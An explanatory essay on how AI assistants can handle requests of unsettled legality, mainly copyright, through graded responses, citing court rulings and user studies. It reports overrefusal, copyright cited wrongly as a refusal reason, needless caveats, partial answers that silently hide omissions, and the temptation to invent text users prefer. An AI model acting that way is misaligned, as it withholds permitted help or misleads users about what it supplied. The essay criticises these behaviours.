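# Graded compliance: how AI assistants should answer requests whose legality is unsettled

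## What makes a request legally uncertain

Graded compliance is a way for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to handle requests that may or may not be lawful. The assistant chooses how much of a request to fulfil, and in what form, instead of only complying or refusing. Most of the hard cases involve copyright, because people constantly ask assistants to work with other people's writing.

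A request is legally uncertain when nobody can know, at the time the user makes it, whether fulfilling it is lawful, because the law, the facts or the country whose law applies is unclear. For example, a user might ask for four things about a novel published last year: a summary of chapter three, two pages quoted word for word, a paraphrase of the scene in which the heroine leaves home, and a new short story in the author's style. A lawyer would have to consider each separately, and would probably want to know who the user is, where she lives and what she plans to do with the text, none of which the assistant usually knows.

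### Wording, facts and ideas

Copyright gives an author control over a work's expression, which includes its wording, selection and arrangement, but not over its facts and ideas. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, quotes the Supreme Court: "No author may copyright his ideas or the facts he narrates." So anyone may write a novel about a daughter who leaves home, or report that the heroine of an existing novel leaves home in chapter three. Printing that novel's own sentences about it requires permission or a legal excuse. Retellings are harder to judge. A novelist invents events as well as sentences, so a retelling that follows a scene turn by turn, in the same order, can take a good deal of expression without repeating a phrase.

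American courts handle this middle ground with the substantial similarity test, which determines whether a new text takes enough protected expression from an older one to infringe. The Ninth Circuit's *17.19 Substantial Similarity—Extrinsic Test; Intrinsic Test* divides it into two comparisons, and a plaintiff has to win both. The extrinsic test objectively compares specific expressive elements. The intrinsic test is whether an ordinary, reasonable audience would find the two works substantially similar in their "total concept and feel".

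Before making the objective comparison, judges set aside the parts of a work that copyright doesn't protect. IP Update, a law blog, describes how the Ninth Circuit did this in a dispute over the 2022 film *Top Gun: Maverick*. Ehud Yonay had written a magazine article in 1983 about the US Navy's fighter school, and after his death his widow and son sued Paramount Pictures over the film. The court filtered out the article's unprotectable elements, including its facts, and compared only what was left. Much less of a novel would be filtered out, which is one reason why summarizing chapter three of a novel is riskier than summarizing a news report.

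Judges on the court that applies the intrinsic test have criticized it. In January 2026 a photographer named Sedlik lost an appeal because a jury had implicitly found no intrinsic similarity between his photograph and the works he complained of. According to IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz*, Judge Wardlaw, joined by Judge Johnstone, accepted the outcome but called the test fundamentally flawed, since comparing "total concept and feel" is hard to reconcile with a statute that does not protect concepts. This criticism bears directly on the user's fourth request, because a new story in the author's style might share only the concept and feel of her novels.

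A text that is substantially similar may still be lawful. Fair use is the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying after a court has weighed four factors, and whoever relies on it has to prove it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use* goes through the factors for lay readers:

- the purpose and character of the use, where teaching, criticism and uses that add something new do better than commercial copying
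- the nature of the work, where a novel or song leaves less room than a technical article or news item
- the amount taken, by importance as well as by length
- the effect on the market for the original, including the effect if everybody did the same

The two quoted pages come from a work of fiction, which counts against copying under these factors. Two pages out of three hundred is not much, but courts have sometimes rejected the defence for a small extract that was the "heart" of a work, and these pages may contain the ending. The other two factors depend on how the user uses the pages. A reviewer who analyses the passage has a strong claim, while someone assembling a free copy of the book two pages at a time has hardly any. The Office warns that no percentage or number of words or pages is safe, since courts decide each case on its facts.

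### The European list of exceptions

European Union law has no general defence of this kind. Anyone who reproduces protected text needs the author's consent unless a specific exception listed in legislation applies. Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024), a group of German computer scientists and lawyers, set out these rules in *LLMs and Memorization* and then tested language models against them.

Quotation is the exception that matters most for the novel. It covers a passage only if the person quoting embeds it in a new text and uses it to illustrate an assertion, defend an opinion or allow an intellectual comparison. On that reading, an assistant that prints two pages of the novel with no text of its own is not quoting in the legal sense, even if it adds quotation marks. The user may be quoting once she puts the pages into an essay and uses them for one of those purposes.

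Short extracts are not automatically lawful to reproduce either. European law has no exemption for trivial amounts, and it protects even a brief piece of a novel if the piece is original enough to count as the author's "own intellectual creation". Changing some words does not necessarily make copying lawful, because German courts still find a reproduction where the new text keeps the unique character of the old one and makes the same overall impression. The closest thing to a safe length comes from a German statute on platforms for user uploads, which presumes, under some further conditions, that reproducing up to 160 characters (two or three lines of a paperback) is lawful. Mueller and colleagues used that figure as a cut-off in their experiment, but legislators did not write the rule for chatbots.

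A closed list of exceptions is probably more predictable than four factors for bare quotation, but for other uses the exceptions themselves are vaguely worded. One of them permits pastiche, which might protect some imitations, and Mueller and colleagues reported in 2024 that lawyers had no consensus on what the word covers.

### Unsettled law, unknown facts, unknown country

Some requests are legally uncertain because no court with authority over the question has answered it. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the first US appellate ruling on whether training an AI system on protected text can be fair use. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had built a legal search tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of points of law on the legal database Westlaw. The judges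 stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test how far the reasoning extends almost immediately.

Even the line between idea and expression is in dispute there. The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the decision misapplies merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The ruling also concerns what a company put into its system, whereas the user with the novel is asking about output.

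Europe is at an earlier stage. *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian web publisher complains about a chatbot's reuse of its news articles, is the first generative AI case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges on 3 November that such reuse can infringe in some circumstances (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026), but his advice does not bind them. The judges are only now beginning to deliberate, according to the court's press release on the opinion (*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The judgment may not settle much for novels, because the publisher relies on a separate right that EU law gives to press publishers. The publisher confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles themselves (Rijo, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, 2026).

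Even when the rule is clear, a request can be legally uncertain because the assistant doesn't know the facts. The user who wants the scene paraphrased may be the novelist reworking her own chapter for radio, someone with a licence from the publisher, or someone running a website that fills its pages with other people's stories. Her message could be identical in every case. Old books raise a similar problem. European copyright runs for 70 years after the author's death, so whether a forgotten novel is in the public domain can depend on a date of death that no reference book records. Fair use adds to the uncertainty because two of its factors, purpose and market effect, depend partly on what the user does after the conversation. An assistant can ask her, but it generally can't check her answer, and no answer could settle a question that the law itself leaves open.

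Legality also depends on which country's law applies. Hermann Hesse published *Siddhartha* in Germany in 1922 and died in 1962. In the United States, copyright in books published before 1931 has expired, so anyone there may print the German text in full. In Germany, the copyright lasts until the end of 2032. A request in German for the first chapter is therefore lawful or doubtful depending on the user's country, which the assistant may not know. Mueller and colleagues confined their legal analysis to Europe because copyright laws vary too much around the world for one common threshold.

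The user's location may not decide the matter either, since a person in Budapest can use an Irish company's service that runs a model trained on another continent. Szpunar asked two questions about territory in his opinion, whether EU law can protect works against training outside the Union and whether it may govern a chatbot's answers. He concluded that it may govern the answers.

### Where the words in an answer come from

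Two answers can match word for word and still raise different legal questions, because the words reached the assistant by different routes.

Memorised text is text that a model can reproduce from its training. Developers train a language model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it becomes more likely to generate text resembling the training examples. This mostly produces general patterns, but a pattern can be so specific that it amounts to one passage. The U.S. Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on AI training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, in May 2025. The report mentions an experiment with a famous nonsense sentence by the linguist Noam Chomsky, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 the first word. The probability of "green" coming next was 20%, and every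 later word had a probability above 90%.

How often this happens with protected books is disputed. AI companies told the Office that their models contain no copies of the training data, or that memorisation is a rare and unintended fault. The Office replied, persuasively, that if a model produces a protected passage that nobody put into the prompt, the passage must exist in some form in the weights. In that case the output is probably an infringing copy (subject to fair use), and there is a strong argument that duplicating the weights also copies the passage. Hong reported for Courthouse News that at the *Like Company* hearing, Google's lawyer acknowledged that memorisation cannot be completely ruled out in statistical systems, but denied that there was any evidence the model had reproduced specific articles.

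Whether a model can quote the user's novel at length depends largely on how popular the book is and when it was published. Mueller and colleagues review earlier research that found models reproduce more text from popular books. If the novel was published after the developer finished collecting training data, the model has no memorised text from it, and two pages of "quotation" will be invented unless the assistant has the book from another source.

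The assistant may have got the text from the user. Suppose she pastes chapter three into the conversation and asks for a summary. The Office's inference about the weights no longer holds, because the expression came in with the prompt. She already has the text, so a summary for her own use is presumably less likely to cost the author a sale. It is still uncertain whether she had any right to copy the chapter and what she will do with the result, which matters because pasting a text in doesn't give anybody the right to sell a close paraphrase of it.

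The remaining route is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which the system looks up relevant documents when a question arrives and gives them to the model along with the prompt. The documents may come from a database the developer filled in advance or directly from the web. The U.S. Copyright Office says both arrangements involve copying and wants a fair use analysis for them separate from the one for training. Training uses an enormous mixture of works to build a tool for many tasks, whereas retrieval picks out one article because it bears on the question. A system that then summarises the article has a weaker claim to be doing something new with it than one that only links to it.

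When a chatbot retrieves an article, Szpunar thinks it also matters whether the access was unlawful, for instance because the chatbot got round a paywall. According to Rijo, Szpunar did not accept that publishers who leave articles open on the web have implicitly agreed to let chatbots reuse them.

Even lawyers have struggled to distinguish these routes. Before the opinion appeared, the European Copyright Society, a group of academics, complained that the Hungarian court had confused chatbots, language models and search engines in its questions, and training with the display of answers. Szpunar did separate training from answers. He called the training questions hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, and advised the judges to concentrate on the answers.

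### Requests that raise no doubt

Many requests about books are clearly legal or clearly illegal, and neither kind needs a graded response. If a user asks for all of last year's novel as a file to sell and says he has no licence, he is asking for help with piracy, and the assistant should refuse. Copyright doesn't restrict sharing the name of a novel's heroine or the opening page of *Pride and Prejudice*, so the assistant should answer requests for these in full. Refusing or needlessly cutting down a request that the assistant could properly have fulfilled is called overrefusal. An assistant overrefuses if, for example, it withholds the page of Austen because the request looks like one for a protected novel.

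## Refusal, redirection, partial answers, caveats and full answers

Between refusing outright and handing over everything, an assistant has several other ways to respond to a legally uncertain request. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, distinguished five response strategies and tested how people react to each. Adapted to copyright, they are:

- Direct refusal: the assistant declines in a few words and gives no reason.
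- Explained refusal: the assistant declines and says why.
- Redirection: the assistant declines but offers a different, lawful way to reach the same end.
- Partial compliance: the assistant serves some of the request and withholds the part most likely to be unlawful.
- Full compliance: the assistant delivers everything the user asked for.

A caveat is a statement about legal doubt, sources or limits that the assistant adds to an answer without changing the rest of it. It can accompany any of the five types of response.

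Suppose a user asks for the full text of a newspaper article about her town council's decision to close a swimming pool. The article is behind a paywall. The assistant has the text from a search, but it can't tell whether the newspaper allows it to pass the text on, or whether the user subscribes. It could respond in any of these ways:

| Response | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't provide that article." |
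| Explained refusal | "I can't provide the full text, because I don't know whether the newspaper allows copying." |
| Redirection | "I can't provide the full text. Your public library may offer free access to the newspaper, so try its website." |
| Partial compliance | "The council voted seven to four to close the pool in March, mainly because of the cost of repairs." |
| Partial compliance with a caveat | "I've summarised the article instead of reproducing it. The council voted seven to four to close the pool in March, mainly because of the cost of repairs." |
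| Full compliance | "Here is the article," followed by every paragraph. |
| Full compliance with a caveat | "Here is the article," followed by every paragraph and then "Check with the newspaper before you republish this." |

### Telling the responses apart

Responses should be classified by what the user receives, whatever the assistant announces. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* to classify responses from 16 models, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then provide the material, or agree to provide it and then don't. An assistant that begins with "I can't reproduce this article" and then prints all of it has fully complied.

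A refusal can end with an offer of help without redirecting the user. Li and colleagues distinguish alternatives that a model only offers from those it carries out. Asking "Is there anything else I can help with?" gives the user nothing, but pointing her to the library may get her the article. In their data, 55% of refusals included a bare offer or a change of topic, and 39% included a substantive alternative.

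Summaries are harder to classify. Li and colleagues count an answer as partial compliance only if it delivers a recognisable part of the requested output. They would probably classify a summary of the pool article as a refusal with an alternative, since the user asked for the text. For copyright, it makes more sense to call the summary partial compliance, because it gives her the facts in the article without the protected expression.

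A partial answer can contain so little of what was requested that it amounts to a refusal. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025), which evaluates how models that handle both images and text treat copyrighted material, calls an answer an indirect refusal if it is irrelevant or doesn't directly address the request.

When an assistant explains a refusal, the reason it gives may be wrong. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT models occasionally cited copyright when they refused to process text from Wikipedia, which anyone may reuse under an open licence. Even a plausible reason can claim too much. Li and colleagues found that 70% of refusals rested on the wrongness of the request, a category in which they include illegality, while only 6% cited the developer's own rules. If a request is legally uncertain, an assistant that says "copying this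 would be illegal" is claiming something nobody knows. It could accurately say "I don't know whether the newspaper allows copying." If the assistant has never had the article, it should say that instead, because otherwise the user will think it is withholding the text.

### How people rated each response

Zheng and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States, each of whom rated eight exchanges with a chatbot, for 3,840 ratings. The researchers paired each of 20 questions that look harmless by themselves with a benign motive and a malicious one. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the questions and motives, and human annotators checked that each motive was clearly benign or clearly malicious. For example, a participant might ask how to make fire without matches while playing either a camper who wants to learn survival skills or someone who may need to burn evidence. The questions covered dangerous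 topics, offensive language, false information and privacy.

GPT-4o had also written all five kinds of response in advance. Some participants received full answers when their motive was benign and one of the four more restrictive responses when it was malicious. The others received full answers when their motive was malicious and a more restrictive response when it was benign.

After each exchange, participants rated the response on several seven-point scales. The table gives the average ratings for full compliance and, below them, how far each other strategy's ratings differed from those averages. Higher numbers are better except for frustration.

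| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance (average) | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Explained refusal | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

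Partial compliance lowered scores less than half as much as direct refusal did on every measure. Explaining a refusal made it seem much more transparent but only slightly more helpful, as one would expect when the user still doesn't have what she wanted.

Motive accounted for only 0.04% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, compared with about 22% for the choice of strategy. Zheng and colleagues also report that participants playing a malicious role liked refusals less, but this is hard to interpret because no participant received refusals under both kinds of motive. The best predictor of satisfaction was how well participants thought the response matched expectations about what the chatbot should share. That finding may be less informative than it looks, because participants gave both ratings in the same survey, and someone pleased with an answer tends to rate it highly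 on everything.

People preferred full answers even when they were playing someone with a harmful plan, which is a good reason not to base policy on these ratings alone. The ratings measure what the person asking likes, but the answer may harm someone else, such as the newspaper in the case of the pool article.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They had 599 people in the United States rate an AI system's responses to 18 general questions. Some responses were correct and some were false, and most participants also received two or four refusals. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones. An assistant that doesn't have the pool article could therefore please the user by inventing one.

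The same experiment tested whether explaining refusals made participants more satisfied with them. When participants met two refusals, explanations raised average satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When they met four, the increase, from 1.24 to 1.41, was not statistically significant. The explanations were about missing or conflicting information, so the result may not hold for legal reasons. If it does, an assistant that repeatedly refuses on copyright grounds would do little to raise satisfaction by explaining each refusal. However, refusals did not significantly change participants' overall rating of the system, which suggests that an occasional refusal does less harm than the very low satisfaction scores imply.

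### What models do

People liked partial compliance more than any other response except a full answer, but models seldom gave it. Zheng and colleagues collected responses from nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that partial compliance was less common than any of the refusal strategies. The GPT-4 models most often used direct refusal, while Claude most often used redirection.

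Li and colleagues found similar results with a later set of models, though these are no longer the newest. Another model, GPT-5.5, labelled 3.75% of the 3,200 responses as partial compliance, 17% as full compliance and 77% as refusals. But a safety classifier had marked every prompt as unsafe, so these figures are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary requests.

Ten of the prompts concerned intellectual property. GPT-5, GPT-5.3 and all the Claude models refused every one, while Grok 4.20 refused 70% and Gemini 2.5 Pro a little over half. Ten prompts are too few to rank the models, but the spread suggests that developers set different limits on what their models would answer.

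Training may explain part of this. Developers often use a reward model, which scores candidate answers, to train the main model to produce answers that score well. Zheng and colleagues gave all five kinds of response to five reward models and to GPT-4o acting as a judge. These scorers often ranked partial compliance below the three kinds of refusal, and several ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. Their rankings also differed. On questions that looked harmful on the surface, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive. A developer can deliberately reward partial answers, as OpenAI does with safe completion, a training method that favours the most helpful answer the company's safety policy allows.

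### How far the ratings apply to copyright

Zheng and colleagues designed their questions around safety and left out copyright because they wanted ambiguous requests and considered copyright violations "typically unambiguously harmful". Many everyday requests about books and articles don't fit that description, though a request for a pirated novel to sell may.

One of their questions was a request for powerful lyrics from hip-hop songs. The benign motive was to make a playlist for a personal blog, and the malicious one was to start arguments on social media. The motive changed the risk of offence, but a chatbot that printed whole songs could have infringed copyright in either case.

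The choice of subject matters most for partial compliance. In the study, a partial answer gave general information but left out the details someone would need to act on it, so it was bound to disappoint anyone who wanted those details. With an article, the assistant can withhold the wording and still state every fact precisely. A user who only wants to know when the pool closes loses nothing and might rate the summary as highly as the full text, but someone who wants to quote the reporter's opening sentence gets nothing she can use. Averages from the safety study can't predict either user's rating. It is safer to assume that people will dislike a bare refusal, since Nahar and colleagues found the same with quite different questions.

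The participants also played assigned roles and read a single prepared reply. A real user can argue, or supply a fact that changes the answer. For example, if the assistant says it doesn't know whether copying an article is allowed, the user might reply that she wrote it.

### Partial answers that hide what is missing

In the study, Zheng and colleagues specified that a partially compliant response should look cooperative while being deliberately vague or incomplete, without stating that anything was missing. They call the result "an illusion of compliance". The definition at the start of this section does not require a partial answer to conceal that it is incomplete.

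Many people would call it dishonest for an assistant to leave out part of an answer without saying so. Suppose a user asks for an article about a pool closure, and the assistant prints all of it except the last two paragraphs, which report that the council will reconsider the closure in June. If the assistant doesn't mention the omission, the user has no reason to look for the rest, and she may tell her neighbours that the decision is final. If the assistant had refused, she would at least have known to look for the article elsewhere.

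Participants rated these unmarked partial answers as slightly more transparent than explained refusals, but the ratings can't have reflected actual disclosure. In an explained refusal, the chatbot states that it is withholding something and why, and the partial answers contained no such statement. Perhaps participants liked the partial answers more and rated them higher on every scale. They did notice that something was lacking, since they scored partial answers 1.34 points below full ones for compliance with the request, though they scored direct refusals 4.18 points below. A person who senses that an answer is thin still doesn't know what the assistant left out, or that it did so on purpose.

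*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, lists watered-down help "without telling the user why" among the things Claude should avoid. Anthropic asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is not doing so, but does not require it to give its reasons for declining part of a task.

The assistant can easily fix this by saying "I've summarised the article instead of reproducing it", so the user knows that she doesn't have the reporter's wording and may be missing some details. Giving a reason is often useful too, but the answer is honest without one.

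In some safety cases, an assistant should arguably not say what it has omitted, because telling a would-be poisoner which step is missing also tells him what to look for. This hardly applies to the pool article, since the user already knows that the full text exists and where the newspaper keeps it.

How much an assistant needs to disclose about what it left out or changed depends on what the user would otherwise believe. If she asks what an article says, a summary is a full answer, and she won't expect it to contain everything. If she asks for the full text and receives one sentence, she can see that it isn't the article, but a disclosure still helps because she might think the assistant had misunderstood her. Disclosure is essential when the assistant prints the first eight of ten paragraphs or writes a paraphrase that could pass for the original.

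The study doesn't show how much a disclosure would lower user satisfaction, because none of its partial answers included one. A disclosure would make a partial answer look a little more like a refusal, so some of the advantage would probably disappear. It is unlikely that all of it would, since the redirections in the study declined the request openly and offered less of what the user had asked for. Even a large loss would be acceptable, because that satisfaction depends on the user not knowing what was left out.

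### What a caveat can and cannot do

A disclosure of this kind is a useful caveat because it prevents a false belief. Caveats about copyright often achieve less. If the assistant prints all 900 words of the pool article above a line saying "for personal use only", it has still copied the whole article, and the user still has no need to buy the newspaper.

Naming the source usually makes no legal difference either. Gossett (2025), on a university library help page, repeats the standard American advice that acknowledging a source "does not substitute for obtaining permission", and none of the four fair use factors is about giving credit. Credit still matters a great deal for honesty, and a student who copies without it commits plagiarism.

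Attribution does have legal force where the rights holder or the law makes it a condition of copying. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) gives the example of Wikipedia, whose licence lets anyone republish its text on certain terms, most visibly that they cite Wikipedia. An assistant that reproduces a Wikipedia paragraph without credit has broken that term. EU law also requires people who rely on its quotation exception to name the source where possible. The same survey notes that the licences for some paywalled material forbid reproduction altogether. If the pool article has such a licence, adding a credit line would not make copying it lawful.

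Citations also let readers check an answer, but they can mislead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews experiments in which access to sources sometimes helped people spot wrong answers, but citations sometimes increased trust even though the evidence behind them was weak. Those experiments were about accuracy, but a credit line under a copied article might similarly persuade readers that the newspaper had agreed to the copying.

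A caveat about the law is most useful when the user knows a fact that the assistant doesn't. For example, the German text of *Siddhartha* is free to copy in the United States but not yet in Germany. An assistant that doesn't know where the user is can state both rules and let her apply the right one. The caveat doesn't make the assistant's own copy lawful in Germany, though. If the conversation suggests that the user is there, the assistant should give her less of the text rather than rely on a warning.

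Only the user can know, also, what she will do with a detailed summary of the pool article. She might read it at home, or she might paste it into a commercial newsletter that competes with the newspaper. The caveat "If you plan to publish this, ask the newspaper first" tells her what to do in the second case, and it is particularly relevant if she has mentioned a newsletter. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Can I Use Someone Else's Work?* similarly recommends asking for permission when in doubt, although fair use sometimes permits a quotation without it.

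It is uncertain whether people act on such warnings. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs about finance, health and AI that had a disclaimer in ordinary type, in bold or in a banner at the top, or had no disclaimer. Placement had no statistically significant effect on how much participants said the disclaimer had influenced them. The average influence rating was 3.40 out of 5 for the bold disclaimer and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so it is doubtful that the question measured influence. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence in the information. This small study is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that a standard warning makes people careful.

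More specific wording may work better. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", reduced people's reliance on a model's answers.

Many caveats are uninformative. "This material may be protected by copyright" applies to almost anything written in recent decades, so it doesn't help the user assess the specific text she is asking about. If the assistant adds it to every answer, she will probably stop reading caveats, including the ones she needs. Anthropic lists unnecessary warnings and disclaimers as a fault alongside unreasonable refusals.

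One way to judge a caveat is to ask whether it would change what any plausible user does. The note about *Siddhartha* passes this test because the reader in Munich may decide not to print the book. Adding "for personal use only" beneath a complete newspaper article would change hardly anyone's plans, and an assistant worried enough to add it should consider reproducing less of the article.

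## Summaries and paraphrases

People usually ask for a summary because they don't want to read the whole work, so the author sometimes loses a reader. Substitution occurs when an output serves a reader so well that she no longer needs the original. News publishers in particular say that chatbots cause it.

A summary isn't unlawful just because people read it instead of the original. A court also has to decide whether it copied protected expression. If a neighbour tells the user that the council voted seven to four to close the swimming pool, the user may never open the newspaper, but the neighbour has taken only facts. Substitution and copying don't always occur together. A single sentence naming the murderer in a detective novel may put someone off buying the book, while a long prose retelling of a short poem can take most of what the poet invented and still be useless to anyone who wants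 the poem.

American courts normally compare expression first, using the substantial similarity test, and then consider market harm if the defendant pleads fair use. In his opinion in *Like Company v Google*, Advocate General Szpunar combined expression and market harm in a single test for press articles. Rewording matters under both approaches, but how much it helps depends on the kind of work the assistant is summarising.

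### One judge, two kinds of summary

In New York, Judge Sidney Stein is hearing a large group of copyright cases brought by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The authors object to OpenAI's use of their books in training and to what ChatGPT writes about the books, including accurate summaries and outlines for possible sequels.

OpenAI asked Stein to dismiss the claim about ChatGPT's output, according to *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. OpenAI argued that the authors' complaint contained no examples of output to compare with the books, and that the summaries were like the summaries of news articles that Stein had already found too different from the originals to infringe.

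Stein rejected both arguments on 27 October 2025. To prove infringement, the authors have to show that OpenAI copied their work and that the result is substantially similar to it. For copying, it was enough at this stage that they had alleged that OpenAI had access to their books and that ChatGPT's outputs drew on them. For similarity, Stein agreed to read examples that the authors had filed in reply to OpenAI's motion, and he discussed two at length: a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's fantasy novel *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel.

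When a work mixes protected and unprotected material, courts in New York apply a similarity test based on a "more discerning observer", who must disregard the unprotected parts and compare only the rest. Stein thought such an observer could easily find the summary substantially similar to the novel. He wrote that the summary conveyed the novel's "overall tone and feel" by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original".

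Part of that reasoning is weak. A novel's themes are close to pure ideas, and anyone may write about honour and betrayal in an imaginary kingdom. "Tone and feel" is open to the objection that Judge Wardlaw later made to the Ninth Circuit's very similar phrase. But *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim*, a post on the AI lawsuit blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quotes a more careful passage in which Stein relied on "setting, plot, and characters". American courts have long treated a sufficiently detailed plot as expression, so the decision could rest on that passage alone.

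Stein had ruled the other way on news summaries earlier in 2025, in *New York Times v. Microsoft*. Loeb & Loeb explain that he distinguished the two rulings by saying the news summaries covered only elements that copyright doesn't protect. He added that the summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

Those last differences can't explain why the two results differ, because the summary of *A Game of Thrones*, at about 580 words for a 694-page novel, must have differed from its source in at least some of the same ways. The cases differ in how much remains after the observer disregards the unprotected material. A summary of a news report that gives the main facts in new sentences takes almost none of the reporter's contribution.

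A novelist invents the events as well as the wording, so an assistant can replace every one of Martin's sentences and still reproduce who betrays whom, in what order and with what result. Rewording can therefore be enough to make a summary of a news report lawful, but a reworded summary of a novel can still copy material that copyright protects.

Stein held only that a reasonable jury could find some of the outputs too similar, not that ChatGPT's summary infringes. That was enough for the claim to survive a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the claim could succeed. Stein didn't go through the remaining outputs, most of which he called "significantly less detailed", so the ruling leaves open whether a shorter synopsis could infringe. He also expressly took no view on fair use, so OpenAI could lose on similarity and still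 win the case.

### When a news summary follows the article closely

News summaries may also infringe copyright in New York. A group of publishers including Condé Nast, the *Atlantic* and the *Toronto Star* sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, over what they called "substitutive summaries", meaning answers so full that readers would have no reason to open the article. Cohere argued that its answers were not similar enough to the articles to infringe. On 13 November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon, of the same court, refused to dismiss the claim about the summaries, holding that the publishers had plausibly alleged that Cohere copied expression as well as facts.

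The publishers' claim survived because they alleged that the answers followed the articles' wording and structure, which a loose list of facts would not do. Their complaint of substitution described the harm but was not enough to support the claim. On this reading, McMahon's ruling is compatible with Stein's earlier one, since the two judges considered different summaries. Like his ruling on the novels, hers let the claim continue without deciding infringement or fair use.

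### Book reports and Wikipedia

Matthew Sag, a copyright law professor, called the *Game of Thrones* ruling a "fundamental assault" on the distinction between idea and expression in fiction. *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs*, a post on the technology policy blog Techdirt, quotes him at length and adds that the ruling would effectively outlaw many book reports.

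Sag's most persuasive evidence is Wikipedia's plot summary of the novel. It is about 800 words long and includes much of the same material as ChatGPT's summary, such as the central conflict between two families and the secret that sets the series in motion. Few people would say that the Wikipedia entry infringes copyright. If ChatGPT's shorter summary might infringe, thousands of other Wikipedia entries about novels and films might too.

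Sag also thinks Stein's precedents don't fit. Stein compared ChatGPT's summaries with the books in two older cases, a guide to the television series *Twin Peaks* and a set of children's books based on famous novels, but conceded that the summaries were "admittedly less detailed". Sag reasonably considers that an understatement, since the *Twin Peaks* guide was 128 pages long. A fan who had missed several episodes could have used the guide to catch up, and a parent might well buy a simplified novel instead of the real one. It is much harder to name a product that a 580-word summary of *A Game of Thrones* would replace.

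Techdirt overstates the ruling. Its post opens by reporting that a judge had found summaries of novels "very likely infringing", but that phrase is Sag's interpretation of what the opinion suggests, and he added "unless fair use comes to the rescue". Fair use very probably protects an ordinary book report, because a pupil writes it to learn and to comment on the book, and nobody buys it. Wikipedia also has a good fair use argument, as a free reference work that sets the plot beside information about the book's writing and critical reception. The outcome for ChatGPT is harder to predict, because it is a commercial product that will summarise almost any well-known book at whatever length the user wants. The defendants in both of Stein's older cases were commercial publishers, and they lost on fair use as well as on similarity.

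Techdirt replies that fair use is "just the right to hire a lawyer", since a ruling on it costs at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. This is the more serious worry, because OpenAI can afford to defend a summary for years, but the owner of a fan site can't and would probably take the page down after one threatening letter. A rule that judges developed for chatbots could therefore mostly harm people who write summaries by hand.

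According to Szpunar, press publishers complain that chatbots draw on articles from their websites without permission or payment, and that the resulting summaries may replace the articles and eventually threaten the publishers' survival. Kitson (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, reports that traffic to online media has dwindled as chatbots' news summaries increasingly replace search results. A single pupil's book report has no such effect, but a chatbot can summarize the same article for everyone who asks.

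This answer works better for news than for novels. Most people who ask what the council decided want one or two facts, and they don't need the article once they have them. Hardly anyone who would have enjoyed 694 pages of *A Game of Thrones* will settle for a 580-word summary, and some readers will buy the book because the summary interested them. The authors have the better argument on similarity, because a summary of a novel takes more expression than a news summary, which takes little. The news publishers have the better argument on market harm, because a news summary replaces the article for most readers.

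### Szpunar's test for press articles

The right in *Like Company v Google* comes from Article 15(1) of a 2019 EU directive. It lets press publishers control whether online services such as Google reproduce their publications or make them available to the public. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, the right protects a publisher's investment in producing its publications, and covers only their specific form of expression. It gives nobody a monopoly on the news, so a chatbot may repeat the facts in an article, even an exclusive one.

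Szpunar described two ways in which a chatbot that retrieves an article can infringe. In the first, the chatbot gets round a paywall or another effective technical barrier, so its use of the article falls within the publisher's right. The relevant copy here is presumably the one the system makes while retrieving the article, so an assistant could not avoid infringing by answering briefly in its own words.

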